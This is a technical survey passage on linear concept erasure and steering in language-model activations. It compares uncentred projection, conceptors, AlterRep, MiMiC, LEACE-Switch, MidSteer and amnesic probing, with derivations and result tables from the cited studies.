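Many erasers project without centring the data first. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed gender from word vectors this way, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues' formula for mean projection has no centring in it either. For a unit vector $u$, this plain projection is

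$$x - (x \cdot u)\,u \;=\; \underbrace{x - \big((x - \mu) \cdot u\big)\,u}_{\text{mean-preserving projection}} \;-\; \underbrace{(\mu \cdot u)\,u}_{\text{constant shift}}.$$

Expanding the inner product in the middle expression confirms this, because the resulting $+(\mu \cdot u)\,u$ cancels with the final term. Plain projection is therefore erasure plus an unintended steering vector, whose size and sign depend on where the data lie relative to the zero activation vector.

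This effect did not appear in the earlier worked example because the mean of its activations was zero. Shifting all its activations by $(3,\, 0)$ moves the class means to $(3.5,\, 0)$ and $(2.5,\, 0)$ and leaves everything else the same, including the difference in means, $\delta = (1,\, 0)$.

| Edit | Mean of positive reviews | Mean of negative reviews | Constant part | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
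| None | $(3.5,\, 0)$ | $(2.5,\, 0)$ | none | 0 |
| Add $\delta$ | $(4.5,\, 0)$ | $(3.5,\, 0)$ | $\delta$ | 1 |
| LEACE | $(3,\, 0)$ | $(3,\, 0)$ | none | 0.61 |
| Project out $\delta$, centred | $(3,\, 0)$ | $(3,\, 0)$ | none | 1.25 |
| Project out $\delta$, plain | $(0,\, 0)$ | $(0,\, 0)$ | $-3\,\delta$ | 10.25 |

The plain projection sets the first entry of every review to 0. If the classes are normally distributed, more than 99% of the original negative reviews had a first entry above 0. A new linear probe can't detect any sentiment after the edit, but the later layers receive activations that look extremely negative. If the cloud of activations had been at $(-3,\, 0)$, the same edit would have made every review look extremely positive.

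Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, explain that language-model activations are offset from the origin in a consistent direction, and that this offset encodes nothing about the task. The offset does no harm if $u$ is perpendicular to it. Otherwise, removing the component along $u$ subtracts an average of $\mu \cdot u$ in that direction. Since the offset can be much longer than $\delta$, even a modest overlap could shift activations by more than the distance between the classes.

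No test for guardedness can detect this constant shift, because adding a constant doesn't affect covariance. The risk is greatest in a nullifying intervention, where a researcher removes a concept and attributes any change in behaviour to its absence. With plain projection, the change may come from the shift instead. Adding $-(\mu \cdot u)\,u$ without the projection would show how much of the change the shift causes. Centring the projection avoids the problem and requires only the average activation.

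### Gender edits that remove and then add

A projection can steer deliberately if the experimenter chooses the constant. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, which they later published as *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, did this for gender. With $\hat v$ a unit vector pointing from male to female, their edit is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v + \lambda\,\hat v.$$

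The projection removes the activation's component along the gender axis, and the last term sets that component to $\lambda$. Positive values of $\lambda$ should make the output more female and negative values more male. In the decomposition above, the constant part is $(\lambda - \mu \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$, so setting $\lambda = \mu \cdot \hat v$ preserves the mean. Cyberey and colleagues treat $\lambda = 0$, which is projection alone, as removal.

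They computed the vector from the model's own predictions, without labels. Each prompt contained a sentence and asked which gender it described. The disparity score was the probability of female words in the answer minus the probability of male words, and prompts with scores near zero served as a neutral reference. For each gender, they averaged the activations relative to this reference, giving more weight to prompts with more extreme scores. They then scaled both averages to unit length and subtracted one from the other. They used up to 800 prompts per gender and applied the edit at one layer and at every token position.

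The table gives their results for removal ($\lambda = 0$) in eight models. The bias score is the root mean square of the disparity scores over held-out prompts, so 0 means that the model assigns equal probability to male and female answers on every one of them.

| Model | Before | Removing the difference in means | Removing the weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
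| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The "bias" score often counts correct answers as bias, because many of the sentences state the person's gender outright and so call for a large disparity. A low score means that the edit has stopped the model from reporting gender, whether or not the sentence states it. That is the goal of erasure, but it isn't evidence of linear guardedness. The construction doesn't ensure that $\hat v$ points along the $\delta$ for labelled gender, and the experiments measured outputs, not the accuracy of new probes.

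Removing the weighted vector did better than removing the difference in means in six models, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. The quality of the direction may not fully explain this, because a plain projection also depends on the origin. In Qwen-7B, some prompts that the model judged male fell on the female side of zero along the difference in means, so removing that component moved them further towards male. Cyberey and colleagues chose the layer for each vector by counting prompts whose position and disparity score had opposite signs, with more weight on large scores. This favours vectors whose zero lies near the model's own neutral point, so removing the component causes little unintended steering.

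Cyberey and colleagues also conclude that removal works better when positions along the vector correlate strongly with the disparity scores, but their results fit this only loosely. The correlation was 0.98 in both Mistral-Nemo-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, yet removal reduced the bias score to 0.02 in one model and only to 0.32 in the other. How well a direction separates two sets of examples may be an even poorer guide to how well removal works. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, report that the most discriminative direction they tested was the least effective to remove.

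Cyberey and colleagues tested Qwen-1.8B on 1,200 sentences with a missing pronoun, taken from a different dataset, and varied $\lambda$ from $-80$ to 80. Near zero, neutral pronouns were the most likely, and male and female pronouns had similar, lower probabilities. Raising $\lambda$ made female pronouns more likely and lowering it made male pronouns more likely, while neutral pronouns became less likely in both cases. Pure erasure corresponds to a single value of $\lambda$, so it could not have produced this range of results.

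The added constant can override the prompt. When asked to imagine and describe a woman named Tiffany, the unedited Qwen-1.8B described a young woman. With $\lambda = -20$, it described Tiffany as a "tall, athletic man" and a devoted husband and father.

Removal seems to give a sensible result for pronouns because a neutral option exists. For race, Cyberey and colleagues built a vector from sentences in White Mainstream English and African American Language and asked two models to guess the speaker's race. At $\lambda = 0$, the answers "white" and "black" were about equally likely. However, the researchers normalised the probabilities over those two answers, so the experiment can't show how likely the models were to decline to guess.

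An earlier draft of the paper used a different edit, which shows why the constant matters. It added a multiple of the existing component,

$$x' = x + \lambda\,(x \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v,$$

so $\lambda = -1$ removes the component. The draft describes positive $\lambda$ as pushing the model towards female, but the algebra doesn't support this. Multiplying the component by $1 + \lambda$ keeps its sign when $\lambda$ is positive, so inputs on the male side become more male. Replacing the multiple with a constant fixed the problem.

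The draft also demonstrates the origin effect directly. On the missing-pronoun task, positions along the vector in Qwen-1.8B had a correlation of 0.82 with the bias of the output, so the direction was reasonable. But most inputs lay on the female side of zero, including many for which the model preferred a male pronoun, and removal under-corrected the male-leaning ones. Cyberey and colleagues tried subtracting 1.5 times the component, which neither reduced the bias nor fixed the misalignment. They then kept the same vector but moved the zero point by shifting the activations by the average over a third of the examples, and the same strength brought more inputs close to zero.

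### Conceptors

An eraser deletes the directions associated with a concept and keeps the rest. Postmus and Abreu did roughly the opposite in 2024, keeping the directions associated with a target behaviour and shrinking the others. Their tool was the conceptor, a matrix that Herbert Jaeger had introduced a decade earlier to control recurrent neural networks. Given a set of activations that show the target behaviour, let $R$ be the average of $x x^\top$ over the set. The conceptor is

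$$C = R\,\big(R + \alpha^{-2} I\big)^{-1},$$

where the aperture $\alpha$ is a number that the experimenter chooses. Along each principal direction of $R$, $C$ multiplies the activation by $\rho / (\rho + \alpha^{-2})$, where $\rho$ is the mean squared size of the target activations in that direction. The factor is close to 1 where the target activations are large and close to 0 where they are small. An ordinary projection has only the factors 0 and 1, so Postmus and Abreu call this a soft projection. The steering edit is $x' = \beta\,C x$, with $\beta$ setting the overall scale.

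Conceptors have logical operations, and "not $C$" is $I - C$. If $C$ were a hard projection onto a unit vector $u$, then $I - C$ would be exactly the projection that erases $u$. Other researchers had already used negated conceptors to remove bias from models such as BERT.

Postmus and Abreu tested the method on six simple functions, such as giving the antonym of a word or the capital of a country. For each function, they showed the model 100 prompts, each with a list of worked examples, and recorded the activation at the final token. They then gave the model a word with no examples and edited its activations to make it carry out the function. For comparison, they added the average of the same recorded activations instead. They also tried both methods with mean-centring, which subtracts the average activation on general web text. They report these accuracies for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion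 parameters.

| Method | Antonyms | Capitalise | Capitals | English–French | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20.5% | 93.2% | 32.0% | 18.9% | 69.7% |
| Addition, mean-centred | 31.2% | 95.0% | 63.9% | 34.3% | 83.3% |
| Conceptor | 52.1% | 96.7% | 81.6% | 59.0% | 91.6% |
| Conceptor, mean-centred | 52.8% | 96.3% | 85.3% | 61.3% | 91.9% |

The conceptor outperformed addition on every task, by a wide margin on the harder ones, and also did better in the larger GPT-NeoX. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the figures are the best over all layers and settings, and Postmus and Abreu tried 24 settings per layer for the conceptor but only 8 for addition. They scored only the first token of each answer and left the effect on the model's general abilities for later work. Still, the extra tuning is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on French translation, where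 the conceptor scored 59% and addition 34%.

This might seem to contradict the claim that removal can't steer. A conceptor only rescales components that are already there, so an activation with nothing along the target's directions would gain nothing. The constant part of the edit resolves the puzzle. For a conceptor it is

$$(\beta C - I)\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation on the inputs being edited. Since activations share a large offset from the origin, $\mu$ is long, and the conceptor moves all of them by the same substantial vector. It keeps the part of the offset that matches the target activations and shrinks the part that doesn't.

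Mean-centring doesn't remove this effect entirely. The centred edit is

$$x' = \beta\,C\,(x - \mu_{\text{web}}) + \mu_{\text{web}},$$

with $C$ computed from centred activations and $\mu_{\text{web}}$ the average on web text. It would preserve the mean if the inputs averaged $\mu_{\text{web}}$. But every test input was a single word followed by a colon, which is hardly typical web text, so a constant part of $(\beta C - I)(\mu - \mu_{\text{web}})$ remains. Postmus and Abreu didn't measure how much of the steering comes from this constant and how much from the varying part. Adding the constant alone would be an easy way to find out.

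The class gap after a conceptor edit is $\beta C \delta$, which is generally not zero, so the edit doesn't guarantee erasure either. But it can specify a target without negative examples. To steer towards French translation, one needs activations from French translation but no definition of "not French". *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* returns to concepts with two poles and describes conceptors as bipolar filters that capture a concept's whole subspace rather than just one end of it.

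## Affine edits that set a concept to a chosen value

Cyberey and colleagues set gender to a chosen value by projecting it out and adding a hand-picked constant. Other researchers have tried to get the new value from the erasure calculation. LEACE is the smallest edit that makes the covariance with the label zero. One can instead look for the smallest edit that sets this covariance, or the class means, to some other value.

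### Pushing activations across probe boundaries

The earliest attempt built on INLP and came from linguistics. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) studied how BERT fills the blank in "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The answer is "is", because the verb belongs to "skater". A model that wrongly took the blank to be inside the relative clause, "the officers love", would prefer "are". Setting the information about clause boundaries, instead of erasing it, therefore gives definite predictions: "inside" should favor "are", and "outside" should favor "is".

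Their method, AlterRep, starts from the perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_m$ that INLP removes. Let $x_N$ be the part of the activation that INLP keeps. AlterRep puts the removed components back with the sign that the experimenter wants:

$$x^{\pm} = x_N \pm \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} |u_i \cdot x|\, u_i.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the edit keeps each component that already has the desired sign and reverses the sign of each one that doesn't. Larger values of $\alpha$ also increase the magnitude of both kinds of component. Since the vectors are perpendicular, changing one component doesn't affect the other probes' scores, so every INLP probe assigns $x^{+}$ to the positive class and $x^{-}$ to the negative class.

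The absolute value means this edit isn't strictly affine. It also sets only the sign of each component. With $\alpha = 4$ and a positive target, a component of $-2$ becomes 8, while a component of 0.1 becomes only 0.4, so an activation near a probe's decision boundary stays close to it.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained the probes on template sentences to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. All the verbs were in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form in the singular and plural, so the probes were unlikely to learn number by accident. The researchers kept eight directions, set $\alpha$ to 4, and edited BERT's activation at the blank, one layer at a time. They measured error as the probability of the wrong verb divided by the total probability of "is" and "are".

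Before the edit, this error was 8% on sentences whose two nouns differed in number. Pushing the blank "inside" the clause raised the error by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7 of 12. Pushing the blank "outside" lowered the error by at most 2 points, with overlapping error bars, but there was little room for improvement. On the sentences where BERT originally preferred the wrong verb, the "outside" edit lowered the error by up to 16 points.

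In the control experiments, replacing INLP's directions with eight random ones had very small effects that didn't fit the predictions. Sentences without a relative clause, or with two nouns of the same number, showed no significant change at $\alpha = 4$. At $\alpha = 8$, errors rose somewhat in these sentences too, perhaps because the edited activations no longer resembled real ones. The edit had its predicted effect only in the middle layers, although probes could detect clause boundaries with over 90% accuracy in every layer.

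### Matching the target class's mean

AlterRep relies on probe weights, which have the weaknesses described in earlier sections. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) uses class means instead. Singh and colleagues wanted to reduce toxicity, and erasure wouldn't make a model favour harmless text. They therefore looked for the smallest affine edit that moves the mean of the source class onto the mean of the target class and leaves the target class unchanged.

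To turn negative reviews into positive ones, the edit $r(x) = Ax + b$ must satisfy $r(\mu_0) = \mu_1$. Splitting the edit into a constant part and a varying part, this time within the negative class, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert r(x) - x \rVert^2 \mid Z = 0\big] = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert (A - I)(x - \mu_0) \rVert^2 \mid Z = 0\big].$$

The constraint fixes the first term, and $A = I$ makes the second term zero. The best edit is therefore

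$$x' = x + \delta \;\text{ for negative reviews}, \qquad x' = x \;\text{ for positive reviews}.$$

This is steering with $\delta$ at a strength of 1, applied only to the negative reviews. It makes the class means equal, so the edit achieves linear guardedness as well as steering. Adding $\delta$ to every review would leave the means as far apart as before.

Oracle LEACE is closely related, and Singh and colleagues note that it was derived at about the same time. It moves both classes to the overall mean. If we then add $(1-p)\,\delta$ to every representation, positive reviews return to where they started and negative reviews have moved by exactly $\delta$. In the worked example, this extra shift raises the mean squared change from 0.25 to 0.5.

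The edit depends on the class label, which isn't available while a model is running, so Singh and colleagues had to predict it. In their gender experiments, a small neural network identified source-class activations with 96.8% accuracy. The edit leaves a source activation unchanged if the network misses it, and wrongly shifts a target activation by $\delta$ if the network mistakes it for source. If the error rate is $e$ in both classes, a gap of $2e\,\delta$ remains between the means, which is about 6% of the original gap in these experiments. In the worked example, where the classes overlap heavily, assigning each activation to the nearer class mean is wrong 31% of the time and would leave 62% of the gap.

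### Matching the covariance as well

Equal means don't stop nonlinear classifiers, so Singh and colleagues also derived an edit that gives the source class the target's covariance. Writing $S_0$ and $S_1$ for the covariance matrices within the negative and positive classes, the smallest such edit changes each negative review to

$$x' = \mu_1 + T\,(x - \mu_0), \qquad T = S_0^{-1/2}\big(S_0^{1/2}\, S_1\, S_0^{1/2}\big)^{1/2} S_0^{-1/2}.$$

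This edit is called MiMiC, for minimally modified counterfactuals. Multiplying out $T S_0 T$ gives $S_1$, as required. In one dimension, $T$ is the ratio of the standard deviations. If positive reviews have twice the standard deviation of negative ones, MiMiC moves a review from half a unit below the negative mean to one unit below the positive mean. If the two classes have the same covariance, $T$ is the identity and MiMiC reduces to adding $\delta$.

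The same formula appears in optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another while moving its points as little as possible, where it is the solution for normal distributions. If both classes are normal, MiMiC makes their distributions identical, so no classifier can separate them. For other distributions, it guarantees only that the average squared distance between two biographies after the edit is the same whether their subjects share a gender or not. On average, this addresses Gonen and Goldberg's finding that words kept clustering by gender after projection, but individual neighbourhoods could still contain more of one gender than the other.

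Singh and colleagues tested both edits on the short biographies used in earlier erasure studies. They edited the activations, trained a new logistic regression to predict each person's profession, and measured the difference in how often it correctly classified men and women in each profession. The table gives the root mean square of this difference over 28 professions, so a lower value is fairer.

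| Model | No edit | LEACE | Mean matching | Mean and covariance matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

Mean matching and LEACE give nearly the same results, as expected, because both equalise the means and the new classifier can absorb any constant shift. The experiment measures erasure, so it hardly matters that mean matching moved the male biographies to the female mean. In preliminary tests, the choice of target gender also made little difference.

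Matching the covariance helped in all three models and lowered accuracy at predicting professions by at most 1.6 percentage points. It also did better on neighbours, with about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours sharing its gender, the chance level for this dataset. But in a second experiment, on the dialect and sentiment of tweets, it was no better than matching the means.

Singh and colleagues' main test of steering was on toxicity. They fitted both edits to the activations of GPT-2 large on comments that people had rated as toxic or not. As the model continued 10,000 harmless prompts, they edited its final activation at each step where it was closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless mean. An automatic classifier then rated the toxicity of 25 continuations of each prompt.

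| Edit | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Toxic share | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 25% | 24.7 |
| Mean matching | 0.33 | 16% | 28.0 |
| Mean and covariance matching | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so the less toxic text was also somewhat less fluent. DExperts, an older method that the table leaves out, reached 0.21 and 2% with a perplexity of 27.2. But DExperts and the other methods in the comparison need extra training or gradient computations, which the affine edits don't require.

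So matching the means steers moderately away from toxicity. The comparison doesn't include LEACE or any other eraser, so the claim that erasing toxicity would fail remains an untested argument. The experiment also applied the edit after the last layer, so it can't show how later nonlinear layers would respond.

### Reversing a concept's covariance

The edits in *Representation Surgery* require a way to decide, for each activation, whether to apply them. *MidSteer* avoids this by looking for a single affine map that can be applied to every activation. Because the map is only a matrix and a constant, a developer can merge it into the model's weights, and the edited model then runs exactly as fast as the original.

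The starting point is projecting out $\delta$, which coincides with LEACE for centred, white data. Doubling the subtraction turns projection into reflection, which sends each activation to its mirror image on the other side of a plane. The *MidSteer* paper asks which problem reflection solves, and the answer is a small change to LEACE's constraint. Instead of requiring zero covariance with the label, one requires the opposite covariance:

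$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(x),\, Z) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,\, Z).$$

The smallest affine edit that satisfies this is LEACE-Switch. For a two-valued label it is

$$r(x) = x - 2\,\frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\;\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

which is the LEACE formula with a factor of 2. In the worked example, LEACE moved the review at $(1.5,\, 1)$ to $(0.8,\, 1)$, and LEACE-Switch moves it just as far again, to $(0.1,\, 1)$. Applying LEACE-Switch twice restores the original activation, so it erases nothing. A new probe would do exactly as well as before with its answers reversed.

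LEACE-Switch exchanges the class means only if the classes are balanced. It reverses each mean's displacement from $\mu$, and the rarer class's mean is farther from $\mu$. If one review in ten is positive, the positive mean moves from $\mu + 0.9\,\delta$ to $\mu - 0.9\,\delta$, far beyond the original negative mean at $\mu - 0.1\,\delta$. The negative mean moves only to $\mu + 0.1\,\delta$. Fitting the edit on equal numbers of each class gives a true exchange.

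Even then, the edit swaps the two classes, which is rarely what a developer wants. An edit that turns toxic answers into helpful ones shouldn't also turn helpful answers toxic. The formulation also assumes that every input belongs to one of the two classes, but if the classes are horses and motorcycles, most texts are about neither.

### Moving one concept onto another

The MidSteer method uses two labels. Let $Z_1$ indicate whether an input has the source concept, say horses, and $Z_2$ whether it has the target concept, motorcycles. Write $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the covariances of the activation with the two labels. The constraint is now

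$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(x),\, Z_1) = \mathrm{Cov}(x,\, Z_2) = c_2,$$

so after the edit, horse inputs should covary with the activations as motorcycle inputs did before. In whitened coordinates, the matrix of the smallest such edit is

$$A = I + W^{+}\,(W c_2 - W c_1)\,(W c_1)^{+}\, W,$$

and the constant preserves the overall mean. The same formula works for several source and target concepts at once, with a column of covariances for each, provided that no source column is a combination of the others. For a single pair, undoing the whitening gives

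$$r(x) = x + \frac{w_1 \cdot (x - \mu)}{w_1 \cdot c_1}\,(c_2 - c_1), \qquad w_1 = \Sigma^{-1} c_1.$$

The edit again has a read direction, which is a discriminant for horses, and a write direction, which is the difference between the two covariances. Each covariance is the share of inputs with the concept multiplied by the offset of their mean from $\mu$. If horses and motorcycles are equally common, the write direction therefore points from the horse mean to the motorcycle mean, and the edit moves the average horse exactly onto the average motorcycle. MidSteer's write direction is then a difference in means again, but between the source and the target instead of between a concept and its absence.

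Setting $c_2 = 0$ recovers LEACE, and setting $c_2 = -c_1$ recovers LEACE-Switch. If the two concepts aren't equally common, LEACE-Switch moves the horse mean to a point short of or beyond the motorcycle mean.

The constraint covers only inputs with the source concept, so it doesn't require motorcycles to stay where they are. On average, they stay there only if the horse discriminant gives them the same score as an average input. Suppose that the data are centred and white, with the average horse at $(3,\, 0)$, the average motorcycle at $(0,\, 3)$ and the average cow, which is a little like a horse, at $(1,\, 0)$. Suppose also that horses and motorcycles are equally common, and that LEACE-Switch uses the contrast between them.

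| Input | LEACE-Switch | MidSteer | MidSteer, five times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse $(3,\, 0)$ | $(0,\, 3)$ | $(0,\, 3)$ | $(-12,\, 15)$ |
| Motorcycle $(0,\, 3)$ | $(3,\, 0)$ | $(0,\, 3)$ | $(0,\, 3)$ |
| Cow $(1,\, 0)$ | $(0,\, 1)$ | $(0,\, 1)$ | $(-4,\, 5)$ |

MidSteer and LEACE-Switch both turn horses into motorcycles, but only LEACE-Switch also turns motorcycles into horses. Neither leaves the cow unchanged, and at the higher strength MidSteer moves it further along the motorcycle axis than a real motorcycle is.

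### Horses, dogs and other concrete concepts

The image experiments closely match this account. The researchers used SDXL, a text-to-image model, and edited the outputs of the layers through which the prompt influences the image. They ran 80 prompt templates with ten random seeds each and used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how well each image matched a word.

All the edits turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. For horse prompts, the pictures' motorcycle score rose from 49.1 to 68.8 under LEACE-Switch and 68.7 under MidSteer. For motorcycle prompts, the score stayed at 70.7 under MidSteer but fell to 53.3 under LEACE-Switch, which produced horses instead. The two methods did about equally well on pictures of cows, pigs and dogs, so the second label helped almost entirely by protecting the target concept, motorcycles.

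Language models needed stronger edits. The next table shows the results of trying to replace the concept "dog" with "cat" in Llama-2-7B-chat. GPT-4o-mini scored the text from 0 to 10 for each concept. The strength multiplies the change that the edit makes, and the theorems set it to 2 for LEACE-Switch and 1 for MidSteer.

| Edit | Strength | Dog prompts: dog | Dog prompts: cat | Cat prompts: cat | Wolf prompts: wolf | Wolf prompts: cat |
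|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.7 | 0.2 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| LEACE-Switch | 2 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| LEACE-Switch | 4 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 9.4 | 0.1 |
| MidSteer | 1 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| MidSteer | 2 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 0.1 |
| MidSteer | 3 | 0.7 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| MidSteer | 5 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

MidSteer had almost no effect at the strength for which the theorem holds. This is possibly because the researchers edited only the outputs of the attention layers, and information about dogs can bypass those outputs.

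MidSteer performed excellently at a strength of 3, and cats remained cats at every strength. At 5, it began turning wolves into cats, as it did with the cow in the example. Replacing horses with motorcycles similarly affected cows, whose cow score fell from 9.8 to 7.8 at a strength of 5. Outputs for prompts about legislators barely changed. Testing an edit only on distant concepts would therefore miss most of its side effects.

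### Toxicity and the missing baseline

The researchers also tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness. They gave the models prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and measured the output's toxicity with a classifier. The unedited Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.371.

| Strength | Scaled projection | LEACE-Switch | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.388 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.371 | 0.343 |
| 3 | 0.369 | 0.344 | 0.309 |
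| 4 | 0.393 | 0.339 | 0.330 |
| 5 | 0.380 | 0.346 | 0.281 |

The main comparison is at a strength of 5, where MidSteer scored 0.281 and LEACE-Switch 0.346. But a full switch takes a strength of 1 in MidSteer and 2 in LEACE-Switch, so this compares five full switches with two and a half. At two full switches each, the scores are nearly identical, at 0.339 and 0.343. MidSteer's advantage may therefore come largely from applying a stronger edit, though this did not harm the unrelated concepts that the researchers checked.

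The results are also noisy. Toxicity with MidSteer rose between strengths 3 and 4, and at a strength of 1 it was above the baseline. Helpfulness stayed at about 0.117 throughout, so the edit made answers less toxic without making them more helpful. In Qwen2.5-14B, where toxicity started at 0.265, MidSteer at a strength of 5 scored 0.256, slightly worse than LEACE-Switch at 0.244.

The projection column deserves a closer look, because the paper labels it "vanilla steering". Its formula is

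$$x' = x - \beta\,(u \cdot x)\,u,$$

where $u$ is the difference in means scaled to unit length. This is a scaled projection. The paper does define steering as adding a multiple of a vector, but its experiments don't test that. They don't include the class-conditional edits of Singh and colleagues either.

The baseline also isn't centred, so it can add an unintended shift, which $\beta$ multiplies. This could help explain why, at a strength of 5, the baseline lowered Llama's average score for preserving unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11, while LEACE-Switch and MidSteer, which are both centred, left it at about 8.5.

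The study shows that whitening, centring and a separate target label improve on reflection. It leaves open whether MidSteer also beats adding the motorcycle mean minus the horse mean. In principle, MidSteer should disturb unrelated inputs less, because a constant vector moves a text about legislators as far as a text about horses. Adding the constant vector to the same models would be an easy experiment and a much better test of whether steering needs the more complex method.

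### Concepts that come in degrees

The concepts so far (sentiment, toxicity and horses) have all been yes-or-no labels. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) sets a concept that can take any value between 0 and 1. Its example is verb bias. English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how strongly they prefer one form over the other.

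The method first finds the directions in which the activations vary most, keeps the top 50, and rescales each to have mean zero and variance one. Call the new coordinates $z$. A regression then predicts the concept's value from them. In its simplest form the prediction is $\hat{y} = v \cdot z + c$, and the smallest change to $z$ that makes the prediction equal a target value $y^*$ is

$$z' = z + \frac{y^* - \hat{y}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\; v.$$

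Finally, the method converts $z'$ back into an ordinary activation. The dose is the difference between $y^*$ and the value the fitted regression predicts for the original activation, so activations with different starting values all end with a predicted value of $y^*$. For a fixed $y^*$, the edit is a projection plus a chosen constant, similar to Cyberey and colleagues' gender edit.

Zhou and colleagues edited steering vectors instead of the activations of running text. They made each vector by averaging Llama-2-13B's activations after example sentences that all used the same verb and the same form. Adding a vector to the activation at the verb of a new sentence, from layer 15 onwards, made the model favour the form in the examples. The more the example verb favoured the "to her" form, the more its vector also pushed the model towards that form.

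The edits changed this relationship as intended. Replacing each verb's bias $b$ with $1 - b$ reversed the slope. Giving every verb the same extreme bias nearly flattened the slope, meaning that the vectors for different verbs had about the same effect. Erasure alone could have flattened the slope but not reversed it.

The regression used 50 coordinates but only 22 verbs, so it could partly learn to recognise individual verbs. Zhou and colleagues checked this by predicting the bias of verbs they had left out of the fit. The predictions were good from about layer 10 but weak in the first few layers. The edit already worked at layer 5, where it may depend more on the identity of the verbs than on a general scale of verb bias.

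They also tried to set a second quantity, the mismatch between a verb's usual preference and the form in the examples. Language models respond more strongly to a surprising form when the examples appear in the prompt, but adding the steering vectors unedited doesn't reproduce this effect. Editing the mismatch in the vectors did shift the output as a theory of learning from surprise predicts, again from layer 15 onwards, so the vectors do contain this quantity.

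Zhou and colleagues describe their method as a complement to LEACE. Erasure tests whether the model depends on a variable, while their edit tests whether moving the variable has predictable effects. They also compare their rescaling to LEACE's whitening. The two are closer than they claim, because the 50 rescaled coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so they are already white. With ordinary least squares, $v$ is therefore the covariance between $z$ and the concept, and moving every activation to the average value of $y$ is exactly LEACE within those coordinates. Moving every activation to a different fixed value of $y$ gives the same result plus a constant.

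The match is only approximate for the verb experiments. They used a form of regression designed for values between 0 and 1, and the main results come from editing only the five coordinates with the largest weights. After this edit, the fitted regression still outputs the target value, but a new probe could find verb bias in the other 45 coordinates. Zhou and colleagues report that the model's behaviour did not differ significantly whether they edited one, five or all of the coordinates. They leave an experimental comparison with LEACE to future work.

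## Information a model holds compared with information it uses

The argument for using erasure to test whether a model depends on a concept is that if the output depends on the concept, the activations that produce it must carry information about the concept, so removing that information must change the output. If an experimenter removes the concept and the output stays the same, the model wasn't using it.

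*LEACE* supports this with the data processing inequality, the theorem that no function of $x$ contains more information about $Z$ than $x$ does. If activations contain no information about part of speech, the output computed from them can't depend on part of speech unless that information reaches the output some other way.

If erasing a concept leaves a model's output unchanged, researchers can infer that the model doesn't use the concept, provided the edit removed it completely. More often, they want to infer from a changed output that the model does use the concept. This also requires the edit to change nothing else, because almost any large edit makes a model worse at its task.

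Linear erasure can fail both requirements. Suppose an activation is a single number that is 0 for every negative review and 1 or $-1$ equally often for positive ones. Both classes have mean 0, so LEACE leaves the activation unchanged. A later layer can still separate the reviews perfectly by taking the absolute value, but the experimenter sees no change in the output and wrongly concludes that the model ignores sentiment. Later layers can also restore a concept after an edit, as they did with spatial extent in the astronomy model. If the edit damages other content, the experimenter can make the opposite error and attribute the effects of that damage to the missing concept.

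### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues turned the argument into an experimental method. They studied BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words in a sentence, and six properties of words: grammatical role (dependency label, such as "subject"), fine and coarse part of speech, type of named entity, and whether a word starts or ends a phrase. They used INLP to remove each property from the last layer's activations, then had BERT predict the word. In the first version of the experiment, BERT could see the word, so its accuracy before any removal was high, at 94%.

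The experiment included two controls. The first removes as many random directions as the erasure does, to show how much damage any edit of that rank does. The second gives the model the correct label for the erased property and retrains its output layer, to see whether the label restores the lost performance.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Majority guess | Words correct, random removal | Words correct, INLP |
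|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
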